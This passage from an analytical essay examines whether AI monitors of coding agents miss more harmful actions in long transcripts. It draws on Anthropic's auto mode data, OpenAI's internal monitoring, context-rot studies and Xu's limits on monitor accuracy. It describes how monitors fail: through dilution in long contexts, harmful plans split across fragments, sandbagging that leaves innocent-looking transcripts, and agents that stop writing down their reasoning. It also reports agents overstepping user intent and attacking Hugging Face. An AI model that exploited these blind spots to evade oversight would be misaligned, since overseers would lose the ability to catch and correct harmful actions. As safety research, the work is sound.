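The most direct comparison comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. By default, it used to ask users to approve a command before running it. In "auto mode", which became the default for new sessions on several plans in August 2026, a language model checks the command instead and can block it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives "approval fatigue" as a reason for the change, reporting that users accepted 93% of requests and stopped paying close attention over time.

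Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. In each tester's session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked 13.6% of these commands, and auto mode blocked 89% of them. About 17% of testers who saw the command early in a session blocked it, compared with about 5% of those who had already answered 50 or more requests. Auto mode's rate did not change with the length of the session.

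The argument predicts this result, but the human half of it is less certain than it looks. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the 17% and the 5% come from different people, and those who got through 50 requests may have been quicker to click from the start. The testers also worked in an artificial environment where mistakes had no consequences for them. Anthropic, which sells the product, reports only detection rates, so we can't tell whether the testers lost sensitivity or became more reluctant to object.

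A monitor that does not tire can still keep making errors at the same rate. In an earlier evaluation, Anthropic collected 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and auto mode missed 17% of them, or about nine. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checking model had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. For example, a user who asks the agent to clean up a proposed code change has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. A person might learn from this mistake, but a model with fixed weights and no memory is as likely to make it again on the next call.

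### OpenAI's deployment figures

The practical appeal of monitors that do not tire is clearest at the scale at which companies now use them. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) reports that Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, or one to two in every thousand, which implies that they check 50 to 100 million. At ten minutes each, reading 50 million transcripts a week would take more than 200,000 full-time staff. People at Anthropic review about 50 a week, chosen from the flagged transcripts after automated filtering.

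In March 2026, OpenAI published an account of how it monitors the coding agents its staff use. According to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026), it had monitored tens of millions of transcripts over five months. The monitor, which ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking, read each transcript, including the agent's reasoning, within 30 minutes of the end of the session and gave suspicious ones a severity level. About 1,000 conversations triggered a moderate-severity alert, many of them because staff were deliberately testing the system. No real conversation triggered the highest level, which is meant for cases such as coherent scheming. The monitor flagged every case that employees had reported separately, as well as others they had not reported.

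GovAI replies that the match with employees' reports "tells us little" if employees notice only obvious misbehaviour. Suppose agents take 100 harmful actions and employees report only the 20 obvious ones. A monitor that catches those 20 and half of the other 80 will flag every reported case but miss 40% of the harmful actions. A match is also weak evidence when there are few reports. If there were only ten and the monitor flagged them all, its detection rate even for the kind of cases employees report could be as low as 74% (at 95% confidence).

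The absence of top-level alerts could also mean either that nothing so serious happened or that the monitor missed it. Bainbridge's question about the alarm applies here too. IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI said it could not yet confidently measure how many cases the monitor misses in real use. The monitor got a perfect score on a test in which an agent tries to sabotage code, but OpenAI acknowledged that the test was easier in several respects than real monitoring. The figures also stop in March, four months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

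A five-month total cannot show whether the monitor was as good in the last month as in the first, even if every alert was correct. The figures are evidence that a monitor can keep reading at a scale no human staff could match. The evidence for a constant detection rate comes from the argument about separate calls and from experiments that compare early and late performance.

### What the argument leaves open

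The argument proves that a monitor's chance of flagging a given input, p(x), cannot decline merely because the monitor has already judged many others in separate calls. But p(x) can differ between inputs, and a longer transcript is a different input, so the same harmful command may be harder to detect there even if the monitor hasn't changed. The argument also doesn't apply when a monitor judges several items in one context, or when the monitor or its work changes over months of use.

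Someone who believes AI monitors do not tire could reply that none of this is tiredness, and that developers can avoid much of it by splitting the work into short pieces and having the monitor judge each one in a fresh call, with no earlier verdicts in its context. But the monitor would then miss any harmful plan whose steps look innocent separately, so developers have a reason to give it long transcripts even if detection suffers.

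## The case that AI monitors lose vigilance in their own way

Language models become less accurate as their context fills, an effect called context rot. A monitor's detection rate could therefore fall over a long transcript, much as a radar operator's falls over a long watch, but without the model getting tired. Martin and Roger have tested monitors for this directly, but most of the evidence and the proposed explanations concern language models in general.

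### Why a longer context can hide a detail

Almost all large language models are transformers. In this design, the model processes each token by drawing on the tokens before it, through a mechanism called attention. It gives every earlier token a score, s, for how relevant that token appears to be, and turns the scores into weights:

aᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

The weights always add up to 1, so one token can gain weight only if others lose it. Suppose that one token in a transcript reveals a harmful command and scores 5, while every other token scores 0. Since exp(5) is about 148, the revealing token's weight among n others is 148/(148 + n). The middle column below shows how quickly this shrinks:

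| Other tokens | Weight of the revealing token | Weight if scores grow with the logarithm of length |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60% | 60% |
| 1,000 | 13% | 64% |
| 10,000 | 1.5% | 69% |
| 100,000 | 0.15% | 73% |

The last column shows a remedy. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) proved that attention can stay selective in long contexts if the model multiplies its attention scores by a factor that grows in step with the logarithm of the context length. Some developers, including Qwen's, already do this. So although transformers are prone to the dilution shown in the middle column, the formula does not make it inevitable.

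Near-matches are a bigger problem than irrelevant text. Adding ten near-matches that score 4 to the 100 irrelevant tokens that score 0 cuts the revealing token's weight from 60% to 19%. It would take about 546 more irrelevant tokens to do the same. An agent's transcript is full of near-matches, because a harmful command often looks much like the harmless ones around it.

A real model has many attention mechanisms working in parallel and in sequence, each with weights that add up to 1, so a low weight in one of them does not mean the model has lost the detail. Evidence that dilution causes errors is mostly indirect. Gong and Zhang (2024), in *Self-Attention Limits Working Memory Capacity of Transformer-Based Models*, used a memory test that requires comparing each item with the one N places earlier. As N rose, attention spread over more items, and they suggested that this might explain the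 limit on performance.

Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, tested whether changing a model's attention changes its performance. In three small models, a token 80 places back received 82% to 92% less attention weight than one five places back. They then raised the attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation marks, which some researchers think help a model carry context forward. This increased the weight on those tokens by 16% to 24%, but predictions did not improve in two models, may have got worse in a third, and showed no net change in a fourth. In another test, how quickly a model's attention fell with distance did not predict how well it picked out one fact among four similar ones.

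This is evidence against using average attention to measure what a model can retrieve. It is weaker evidence against dilution in long transcripts, because the largest model had only 3.2 billion parameters and the distances were under 100 tokens. Dangal and Shakya also gave the extra weight to grammatical words rather than to the fact the model needed.

### Position, training and earlier mistakes

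A detail's position in the context can matter as well as the amount of text around it. Dangal and Shakya cite a 2023 study by Nelson Liu and colleagues, who found that models retrieve information much less accurately from the middle of a long context than from the beginning or the end. *Cognitive Fatigue in Autoregressive Transformers* (Marwah, Garimella and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which evidence at the front of the context received five to ten times as much attention as the same evidence in the middle or at the end. Some of that difference may have nothing to do with the evidence, since transformers tend to put a large share of attention on the first few tokens whatever they contain.

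Chroma tried 11 positions in a simple retrieval task and found no notable difference between them. But when it asked models to copy a long list containing one odd word, they placed that word more accurately if it came near the beginning. Position effects depend on the task, so a developer can't assume that a monitor will have the same blind spot in every transcript.

Another possible cause is the shortage of long examples in training. Most documents are short, and few require a reader to connect details hundreds of thousands of tokens apart. A model may therefore accept a much longer context than it has learned to use well. Developers can also extend a model's context limit after most of its training. Chroma, for example, ran Qwen models at up to 131,072 tokens by extending their original limit of 32,768. If training is the main cause, more long examples should reduce the decline without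 changing the transformer design.

Finally, one mistake can lead to another, because a model's own output becomes part of its context. If a monitor writes early in its reasoning that a script only deletes temporary files, its later reasoning may build on that error. Johnson and Huo (2026), in *Simple picture of how output from ChatGPT-like AI shifts*, offer a mathematical account of how output can begin well and then turn bad, in which possible continuations compete within a single attention mechanism. This is a risk for monitors that reason at length or give many verdicts in one reply, but not for monitors that answer in one word, since they have no earlier output to build on.

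### The same question in a longer text

Long texts often pose harder problems than short ones, so a lower score on them does not prove that length caused the drop. Chroma tried to isolate the effect of length by keeping the question and answer the same and changing only the amount of surrounding text. It tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the best available in mid-2025.

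In most of the experiments, Chroma hid a sentence (the "needle") in a long text (the "haystack") and asked the model a question it had to find the needle to answer. The haystacks were collections of essays or research papers. One question asked for the best writing advice the author had received from a college classmate. Chroma wrote eight needles for each haystack, some worded much like the question and others only loosely related to it, and tested them in texts of eight different lengths. In short texts, the better models found even the loosely related needles. As the texts grew, accuracy fell for both kinds, but faster for the loosely related ones.

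A monitor's task is more like finding the loosely related needles. Its instructions may tell it to look for sabotage, but an agent that sabotages an experiment is unlikely to use that word. The monitor has to infer the sabotage from evidence such as a changed number in a settings file.

Chroma also planted distractors, such as a sentence about the best advice from a college professor instead of a classmate. One distractor lowered accuracy, four lowered it further, and the drop grew as the input got longer. Claude models tended to reply that the text contained no answer, whereas GPT models more often gave a confident wrong one. In a monitor, the first kind of error would tend to produce misses and the second could produce false alarms, so two monitors might both get worse with length but need opposite corrections.

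A third result, which surprised the researchers, is that all 18 models did better on average when Chroma shuffled the haystack's sentences into random order. An out-of-place sentence should be easier to notice in a coherent essay, and Chroma has no firm explanation for the result. If the effect carries over to monitoring, a test that pads transcripts with random text will underestimate the decline, because a real transcript follows the logic of the agent's work.

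In a more realistic test, the models answered 306 questions about a user's past conversations. They received either the whole history, about 113,000 tokens, or only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. Every model did better with only the relevant parts. Letting the models reason before answering improved scores in both conditions but did not close the gap. This comparison changes more than length, because a model with the full history also has to find the relevant parts and ignore similar ones, but a monitor has to do that too.

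Chroma makes software that retrieves short passages for models to use instead of long texts, so it has a commercial interest in showing that long contexts work badly. It published its code, and others can easily check the basic result. Its experiments cannot show why accuracy falls, and Chroma does not claim they do.

### Longer runs of repetitive work

A language model's closest equivalent to a human vigilance task is repeating an easy step many times in a single reply.

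Chroma ran a test of this kind in which models had to make an exact copy of a list of between 25 and 10,000 words, all the same except for one (such as "apples" among thousands of "apple"). All the models it scored got worse as the list grew. Some kept repeating the word until they reached their output limit, and others stopped too soon or produced words that weren't in the list. Given a 5,000-word list, a small Qwen model once wrote that it needed to take a break and get some fresh air. Models learn such sentences from text written by people, so the reply isn't evidence that the model was tired.

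Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, measured the decline more precisely. They gave five models three tasks: replacing every letter in a string with the next one in a short alphabet, adding long numbers, and using fixed rules to multiply strings of symbols from quantum mechanics. The models could not run code, and an answer counted as correct only if every part was right.

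If each step had the same small chance of going wrong, independently of the others, the share of perfect answers would fall exponentially with the number of steps, N. It would equal exp(−βN), where β is the error rate per step. Hou and colleagues rejected this formula for all 19 of the curves they fitted. Accuracy stayed high for short strings and then dropped more steeply than the formula allows. They got a better fit by letting the error rate grow with length:

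P(N) = exp(−β₀ N αᴺ⁻¹)

Here β₀ is the basic error rate and α is the factor by which each extra step multiplies it. Suppose a model gets half of all 50-letter strings right. If its errors were independent, it would get 71% of 25-letter strings and 25% of 100-letter strings right. With α at 1.03, within the range Hou and colleagues found, it would get 85% of the shorter strings and 0.2% of the longer ones right. Other formulas with a similar bend fit about as well, so this one describes the decline but does not explain its cause.

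The length at which a model got half its answers right varied widely:

| Model | Letters replaced (13-letter alphabet) | Digits added |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 167 | not tested |
| Grok 4 | 55 | 73 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21 | 344 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16 | 244 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 | 79 |

Claude Sonnet 4 did much worse than Grok 4 at replacing letters but much better at addition, so how long a model stays accurate varies by task. The models wrote more than the lengths suggest, because each prompt contained ten problems to answer in one reply.

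Hou and colleagues conclude that earlier steps affect the error rate of later ones. But mistakes that cause further mistakes within a string cannot explain the steep drop, because the researchers counted only perfect strings, and a single mistake was enough to rule a string out. The chance of making that first mistake must therefore be higher, per step, in longer strings. (A mistake in one string could still have affected the next, since ten shared a reply.) This pattern is closer to a vigilance decrement than a chain of errors is, because performance gets worse before the string contains any mistakes.

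Hou and colleagues don't identify the cause, but they rule out a full context because the strings took up a tiny part of what the models can process. Starting again with a new prompt did help. On the quantum task, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the halfway point at about 80 steps when it did all the work at once. The halfway point rose to 136 when the researchers split each problem into two parts and prompted the model separately for each, and to 155 with three parts.

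Marwah and colleagues went further and gave the decline a name, "cognitive fatigue", and an index to measure it. The index combines three signals that a program can read from inside the model as it writes:

F = 0.40A + 0.35E + 0.25D

A rises as the model attends less to its original prompt. E rises when the model's uncertainty about the next token (its entropy) leaves the range the researchers consider healthy. D measures how far the model's internal state has moved from where it was at the end of the prompt. Each signal runs from 0 to 1.

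In 27,405 texts, nearly all of the index's success came from predicting repetition. Its correlation with the amount of repeated text was 0.82 to 0.86 over a whole output, but only about 0.4 when the researchers used just the first 20 tokens, so the index gives little early warning. It ranked a highly repetitive text above a less repetitive one 97.6% of the time, and entropy alone did so 95.4% of the time. Attention alone did so 30.7% of the time, which is worse than guessing, even though it has the largest weight in the formula. Repetitive text also tends to have low entropy, so the index partly measures the repetition it is supposed to predict.

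These results are weak evidence about monitors. The nine models had between 1 and 13 billion parameters, and the researchers stopped every output at 120 tokens. The index rose steeply within the first five tokens and slowly after that, which is an odd pattern for fatigue. When Marwah and colleagues lengthened the prompt from 192 to 1,446 tokens, attention to it was close to zero from the start, as dilution would predict, instead of declining gradually. They describe "fatigue" as a deliberate analogy and warn that the index does not detect factual errors, and that it detects ignored instructions only when the model also repeats itself.

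### When an instruction competes with a habit

The sharpest declines come from the Stroop test, which psychologists have used since the 1930s. A person sees the names of colours printed in coloured ink and has to name the ink colour while ignoring the word. Because reading is automatic, this is harder when the word and the ink conflict, such as "red" printed in blue. People slow down but stay accurate, even on long lists.

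Suketu Patel, Hongbin Wang and Jin Fan showed models images of lists of one to 40 colour words and tested whether they could name the ink colours. *AI fails classic attention test*, PNAS Nexus' summary of the study, reports that when every word conflicted with its ink, GPT-4o named 91% of the colours correctly in lists of five words, 57% in lists of ten and 15% in lists of 40. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy was steady up to 20 words but fell to 24% at 40. In lists that mixed matching and conflicting words, accuracy on the conflicting ones fell almost to zero. *Advanced AI models suffer a near-total collapse on classic psychology test* (Dolan, 2026) gives lower figures for conflicting lists of 40 words, 1% for GPT-4o and 10% for Claude.

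Length alone does not explain the drop. The study's abstract, reprinted in Neuroscience News' *Stroop Test Exposes Inherent LLM Flaw*, reports that the models stayed excellent at naming colours that matched the words and nearly perfect at reading the words. Dolan adds that they were almost perfect at naming the colours of rows of Xs. They could therefore process all 40 items and identify their colours. In long lists, they failed to follow the instruction to name the colour when a much more practised response, reading the word, was available.

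Patel and colleagues blame the design of transformers, which has no separate mechanism for holding a goal and suppressing responses that conflict with it. Patel also told Dolan that models could probably handle longer lists with more training data, although he would consider that a task-specific skill. The results fit both a limit of the design and a lack of training, because both predict that today's models will fall back on reading. Some of the models solved the test perfectly when they wrote code to identify the colours. Patel considers this a way of avoiding the test, which is reasonable if the aim is to study attention, but a developer who only needs correct verdicts would have no reason to object.

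Other studies confirm that the weakness is more in control than in memory. de Langis et al. (2026) found that language models mostly beat normal human scores on working memory tests, but a larger memory did not go with better performance on control tests. In *CogBattery* (2026), which used a text version of the Stroop test, models' accuracy fell from 92.6% when word and colour matched to 55.5% when they conflicted, while people's fell only from 97.6% to 92.5%.

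The same study included a go/no-go test, in which the subject responds to most items and must hold back on a few. Psychologists use similar tests to study vigilance. The models did well on this one. Overall, their false alarms did not differ reliably from people's, and the nine largest models made none, while people wrongly responded to 21.4% of the items they should have let pass. However, a written test removes the time pressure and the physical urge to press a key, which cause many human errors.

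Monitors may face something like the Stroop conflict when they judge what an agent did while reading many pages in which the agent describes its work as routine. But Patel acknowledges that in few tasks an instruction conflicts with such a strong habit, so the size of the drop is a poor predictor of how many harmful actions a monitor would miss.

### How closely this resembles a human decrement

The models' pattern is broadly similar to that of human observers. The models could do these tasks at short lengths, just as observers detect most signals at the start of a watch, and they got worse when there was more of the same work. Their performance fell more on subtle targets than on obvious ones. Dividing the work into separate calls helped in the one experiment where it was tried, much as breaks helped Mackworth's observers.

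However, the timing of misses differs between people and models. A radar operator starting a two-hour watch is no more likely to miss a signal in the first five minutes than one starting a ten-minute watch. A model that reads a whole transcript before answering can miss a harmful action on the first page because of text that comes after it. When models do worst in the middle of a context, their performance recovers towards the end, whereas a person's usually does not without a break or encouragement.

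The declines also differ in size. Detection fell only modestly in Mackworth's clock test. GPT-4o lost most of its accuracy on one version of a task as the number of words rose from five to 40, but stayed almost perfect on another version with the same images. A tired person would be unlikely to show such a large gap between the two versions.

None of these experiments can show whether a longer text lowers a model's sensitivity or shifts its threshold, because they mostly measured the share of correct answers. Claude's tendency to report that a text contained no answer looks like a stricter threshold, but GPT models' confident wrong answers do not.

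Newer and larger models do better on some of these tests. GPT-5 replaced three times as many letters as the next best model before its accuracy fell to half. In the text version of the Stroop test, models answered with the word instead of the colour far more often than people did. But among the nine models with at least 27 billion parameters, the excess was only about nine percentage points and appeared in just four. Newer models did not do better on every test. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, within its shorter output limit, copied repeated words more accurately than the newer Claude models that Chroma tested.

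TechRadar's *AIs like ChatGPT fall apart in classic Stroop psychological test* notes criticism of the Stroop study for relying mainly on outdated models. PNAS Nexus reports similar results for GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5, but those models, like the newest ones tested by Chroma and by Hou and colleagues, date from 2025. Developers have since replaced them, so the lengths at which their accuracy fell are not safe estimates for a monitor running on a current model. A developer would have to measure those lengths again for each new model, and on the monitoring task itself, since the same model could manage 244 digits in one task and only 16 letters in another.

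## The case that the comparison with human fatigue misleads

A monitor that misses a harmful action late in a long transcript might have missed the same action in a short one. On the third view, many failures would happen at any transcript length, because the transcript lacks the information needed to recognise the harm or because nobody has told the monitor what to check. Most of the auto-mode misses that Anthropic examined, for example, came from misjudging what the user had agreed to.

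Vigilance experiments are designed to exclude such failures. Anyone watching Mackworth's pointer could see every skip, and the observers knew to look for skips, so a fall in detection had to come from the observer. A developer who deploys an AI monitor can't be sure that the problems are visible to it or that it knows to look for them. If the monitor lacked something it needed from the start, shorter transcripts and fresh calls, the nearest equivalents of rest, will not supply it.

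### The most that any monitor could detect

In *The Oversight Gap*, Xu calculates how much a monitor could detect from a single record. The main experiments concern an AI service that many customers share. A customer asks for their own data, such as their delivery address. In a clean run, the assistant gives the right address, and in a violating run it gives another customer's. The monitor reads the exchange and approves or blocks it.

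If the leaked address looks like any other address, nothing in the exchange reveals the leak. It is a leak because the answer would have been different if the other customer's data had been different, and seeing that requires comparing two runs. Xu argues that sandbagging has the same structure, since an agent that does badly on purpose can leave the same transcript as one that can't do any better.

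Xu scores monitors by balanced accuracy (BA), the average of the share of violations they flag and the share of clean records they let through. In terms of the detection rate H and the false-alarm rate F:

BA = [H + (1 − F)] / 2 = ½ + (H − F)/2

A monitor that gives every record the same verdict scores 50%. One that flags 90% of violations and 2% of clean records scores 94%.

The limit on this score depends on how far the records of clean and violating runs differ. Take any set of possible records, and compare how often violating runs and clean runs produce a record in that set. The total variation distance, TV, is the largest difference that any set gives. Now, a monitor in effect picks one such set, the records it flags. H is how often violating runs land in it and F is how often clean runs do, so H − F cannot be larger than TV. Therefore

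BA ≤ ½ + TV/2

This holds for any monitor that reads a single record, however capable. TV describes the best possible observer, whereas d′ describes a particular one.

Xu controlled TV by making some of the leaks absurd, so that a customer who asked for a delivery address might get the blood type "O+". TV then equals the share of leaks that are absurd. At TV = 0, every leaked address is plausible and the limit on balanced accuracy is 50%, which is chance. At TV = 0.5, half the leaks are absurd. The best monitor blocks those and approves everything else, which catches 50% of leaks with no false alarms and gives a balanced accuracy of 75%. A more suspicious monitor would score lower, because blocking some of the plausible answers too would raise the false-alarm rate twice as fast as the detection rate. At TV = 1, every leak is absurd and a monitor could score 100%.

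### Dividing up a monitor's shortfall

Few monitors reach the limit, and Xu divides the distance between a monitor's score and 100% into three parts:

1 − BA = (½ − TV/2) + (TV − TVₖ)/2 + (½ + TVₖ/2 − BA)

TVₖ is the largest value of H − F that a monitor could achieve with the knowledge it has. The first bracket measures what no monitor could detect from the record. The middle part measures what a better-informed monitor could detect but this one lacks the knowledge to detect. The last part measures what this monitor has the knowledge to detect but does not. Suppose half the leaks are absurd, and a monitor has the knowledge of what addresses look like but scores only 60%. Of its 40-point shortfall, 25 points are unavoidable for any monitor, none come from missing knowledge, and 15 come from signal it failed to use.

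To separate missing knowledge from unused signal, Xu added a control in which every leak showed one particular address from the normal list, and clean replies never did. Anyone who knew which address it was could catch every leak, but general knowledge of addresses is no help. The models' averages came out as the formula predicts:

| What a leak looks like | TV | Limit | Models' average | Source of the shortfall |
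|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any plausible value | 0 | 50% | 50.6% | No monitor could see it |
| One particular plausible value | 1 | 100% | 49.8% | The monitor does not know which value |
| A value of the wrong kind | 1 | 100% | 60.9% | The monitor fails to use what it knows |

The surprising result is in the bottom row, where a 20-line program that checks whether the answer is on the list of values for that field scored 100%. The nine language models averaged 60.9%, and the best reached only 70%. Some of the most capable models were among the worst because they gave nearly the same verdict whatever they read.

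### Telling the monitor what to check

Xu then added a short rule to the instructions, telling the models to check whether the answer was of the right kind for the field. Among the seven models that took both versions of the test, average balanced accuracy rose from 58.9% to 83.8%, which closed 61% of the gap. When every leak was plausible, the same rule did not improve accuracy (50.3% before, 49.2% after). This follows from the bound, because no instruction can supply information missing from the record.

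Xu concludes that most of the gap is not due to capability. The rule helped without changing the model, and a trivial program can do the task. A model's general capability also had no detectable link to the size of its gap (rank correlation 0.15, p = 0.71). This last result is weak support, because with nine models a rank correlation has to reach about 0.7 to be significant at the 5% level. Xu leaves the remaining 16.2 points unexplained and accepts that capability may account for some of them.

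The instructions also partly explain the low starting score. The original prompt told the model that it was a privacy monitor for a shared service and asked whether the session was "safe to release", without defining a violation. A model could reasonably judge that a blood type given in place of an address was a harmless mistake. The models also had only 40 tokens for a verdict, which left no room to reason first. This supports the claim that monitors fail because they lack a procedure, but a developer whose instructions already list what to flag should expect a smaller gain. The added rule also described exactly the kind of leak that Xu had planted, which a developer rarely knows in advance.

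### Information without a procedure, and the reverse

When leaks look plausible, a monitor needs more information, and Xu tested two ways of providing it. The first reran the request with different data for the other customer and showed the monitor both answers. If the answers differed, the original answer had depended on the other customer's data. The second showed the monitor the customer's true stored value. Xu tried each method with and without a rule to compare the values and block if they differed.

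| What the monitor had | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 50.5% | 50.4% |
| Two runs | 65.8% | 90.0% |
| The true stored value | 68.2% | 100% |

In the top right cell, the monitor had to imagine the second run and compare its prediction with the real answer. Its prediction matched the true second answer 1.2% of the time, while a random guess among the four possible values would have matched 25% of the time. The models mostly repeated the value in front of them. More reasoning about a single run therefore can't replace running the request again.

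When Xu also offered the models a "cannot verify" option on cases that no monitor could decide, they chose it only 12.6% of the time. Their other verdicts followed their usual bias toward approving or blocking. A small Llama model approved 98% of the leaks, and Claude Sonnet 4 blocked 81% of the clean replies. A developer who sees only the verdicts could easily mistake the Llama model's bias toward approving for inattention.

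A monitor given a precise rule may overlook whatever the rule leaves out. Xu gave monitors two runs to compare and told them to look only at the requested field. They caught 99.7% of leaks in that field but only 1.4% of leaks elsewhere in the reply. When Xu told them to look for any difference, they caught 90.4% of the leaks elsewhere but blocked 75.7% of clean replies.

The same remedy, two runs and a rule, did less well on sycophancy, in which a model agrees with whatever opinion the user has expressed. It averaged 83.9%, but individual models ranged from 50% to 100%, and GPT-4o did worse with the rule (89%) than without it (99%). Apart from this test, Xu's experiments cover one kind of violation, mostly in artificial two-line exchanges. The percentages are also a poor guide to current monitors because the models are old, the strongest being GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. The bound still applies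 because it doesn't depend on the model.

### Evidence from newer models

*Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar weakness with a newer model and more realistic work. It tests agents on office tasks, some of which forbid certain actions. In one task, the user asks the agent to notify "Manager Zhang", but the contact list contains three people named Zhang, so the agent breaks a rule if it writes to any of them without asking first. A program checked the agents' tool calls against the rules. Separately, Gemini 3 Flash judged the same runs using the full transcript and the code that defined the rules.

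The program found 27 violations by five agent models, and the judge missed 12 of them. Two people reviewed each of the 12 without knowing either verdict and agreed with the program every time. When Ye and colleagues gave the judge the services' complete logs, it still missed the same 12 and raised false alarms on two of 50 clean runs. Across all 14 agent models they tested, the judge missed 37 of 96 violations when it had only the transcripts.

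These results complicate Xu's account, because the judge had the information and the rule and still missed the violations. Xu's monitor applied a few sentences to two short exchanges, while the judge in *Claw-Eval* had to find the rule in a grading program and apply it to a run that often included a dozen or more tool calls. Having a procedure is evidently different from carrying it out. *How Effectively Do Security Skills Guide Coding Agents in Vulnerability Detection* (2026) draws the same distinction for agents that look for security flaws, separating gaps in their written guidance from cases where the relevant code was available but the agent did not analyse it properly.

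Running the rule as a program solved the problem in *Claw-Eval*, but this works only for rules that a program can check exactly, and telling sabotage from a repair takes judgment.

Capability probably matters more for judgments of that kind. In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) also divided monitor errors into two types, for monitors that read an agent's written reasoning. An "information gap" means the monitor misreads what the reasoning implies the agent will do. An "elicitation error" means it would fail to recognise the misbehaviour even if told exactly what the agent did. They expect elicitation error to dominate with current models, which is consistent with Xu's view that monitors often fail to use the information they have. But they propose to reduce it with more capable monitors and more computation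 per verdict, as well as better instructions. They did not measure how much each would contribute, so the disagreement with Xu remains open.

Some transcripts may be starting to contain less information. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a report from the UK AI Security Institute, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that make agents possible to monitor are weakening. One of these is agents' need to write their reasoning down. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra, without written working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. For the models the institute had tested earlier, the figure was at most about six minutes. The transcript still shows the agent's actions, so harm can still be visible. But where only the reasoning would have revealed the agent's purpose,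 TV falls, and a more attentive monitor could not make up for it.

### No general length limit

*How Agent Skills Fail under Long Contexts*, a case study from July 2026, found no set length at which the agent it tested started to fail. If context rot worked like a fixed attention span, there would be such a length, and developers could keep every transcript below it. The study tested Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, running on GPT-5.4 mini. The agent audited code by following a "skill", a set of written instructions and checks, and its report had to satisfy 24 requirements.

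The agent passed eight of ten runs with about 11,000 characters of context and three of ten with about 299,000, whether or not the added text was relevant to the audit. On a second task, it passed every run at both lengths. A developer who had tested only one of these tasks would have drawn the wrong conclusion about whether 299,000 characters were safe for the other.

The study is small, and even the drop from eight passes to three could be due to chance (p = 0.07). The pass mark also makes the drop look larger than the underlying change. In the long contexts, the agent still met over 92% of the requirements, but a few omissions were enough to fail a report. If the agent met each of 24 requirements independently, it would pass 79% of the time with a 99% chance of meeting each one, but only 29% of the time with a 95% chance. The perfect score on the second task may mean that the task was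 too easy to show a decline at that length.

Other coding studies have found more consistent declines. In *WitnessGym* (2026), agents had to write a test that exposes a known bug, and every agent did worse when the record of the program's execution was longer. Codex with GPT-5.4 fell from 80% to 52%. But longer records also required the agents to reconstruct more steps, so the task became harder as well as longer. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reviews several such studies, including one in which performance fell substantially beyond 32,000 tokens, and concludes that they "do not identify a universal ceiling". A decline can be gradual or abrupt, and it can affect one type of task but not others.

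### How a missing procedure and a long transcript combine

The second view could still be right despite this evidence, because a monitor can lack a procedure and also get worse as its context grows. *ContextGuard* (2026) found both effects in one experiment on tasks that require a model to learn from its context. A structured self-check raised accuracy by 2.7 to 5.8 percentage points at every context length, but accuracy still tended to fall as the context grew. In the code-auditing study, ten out of ten runs passed with a detailed external checklist, while five passed with a general request to self-check, so better instructions may prevent some failures that appear only in long contexts.

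Under Xu's formula, context rot is a failure to use available evidence. Adding the same harmless text to clean and violating records doesn't change TV, because the evidence that separates them is still there. If the monitor then misses more violations, it is failing to use that evidence. In *Classifier context rot*, Martin and Roger found such misses even though each model's instructions listed the kinds of harm to flag and stayed the same at every length. When Xu tested longer transcripts, two of the seven models got worse even with a second run and a rule.

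The remedies can conflict, however, because splitting a long transcript can separate the steps of a harmful plan. Copying a customer file and publishing a folder may each be routine, but doing both with the same file exposes the customer's data. If the two steps fall into separate pieces, TV can be close to zero for each piece but high for the whole transcript. A developer who treats the monitor as tired and gives it less to read at a time could therefore make it unable to detect a harm that it previously missed only some of the time.

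## Whether monitors miss more in longer transcripts

Most monitors tested on very long transcripts miss more harmful actions in them than in short ones. But some do about as well on long transcripts, and in one study monitors instead became too quick to treat harmless transcripts as suspicious. Much of this disagreement comes from differences in how researchers lengthened the transcripts and what rules they gave the monitors about what to flag.

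### Harmful actions among 800,000 tokens of harmless work

The largest test is *Classifier context rot*, which Martin and Roger published in May 2026. They point out that coding agents' transcripts often exceed 500,000 tokens, whereas earlier tests of monitors rarely used transcripts longer than 100,000. A developer who relied on those tests would be assuming that a monitor works equally well on transcripts five times as long.

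The models tested were Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which were among the best at the time. Each model read a transcript and answered true or false, following instructions similar to those Anthropic uses for its offline monitoring. The instructions listed kinds of harm to flag and legitimate activities to leave alone.

Some of the harmful transcripts came from an existing benchmark, MonitorBench. In these, a coding agent does something subtly dangerous by disabling a firewall. Martin and Roger added genuine, harmless coding sessions before these transcripts. They made other harmful transcripts by taking a genuine session and adding an obviously harmful command, such as one that sends the user's data to an outside address.

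On the firewall cases, the monitors missed harmful actions 2 to 30 times as often after 800,000 tokens of harmless work as in the original transcripts. All three also did much worse on the obvious commands in long transcripts, and none caught all of them.

The ratio can mislead, because it depends heavily on how many actions a monitor missed to begin with. If one monitor's miss rate rises from 1% to 30% and another's from 40% to 80%, the first has the larger ratio, but the second has lost more detections.

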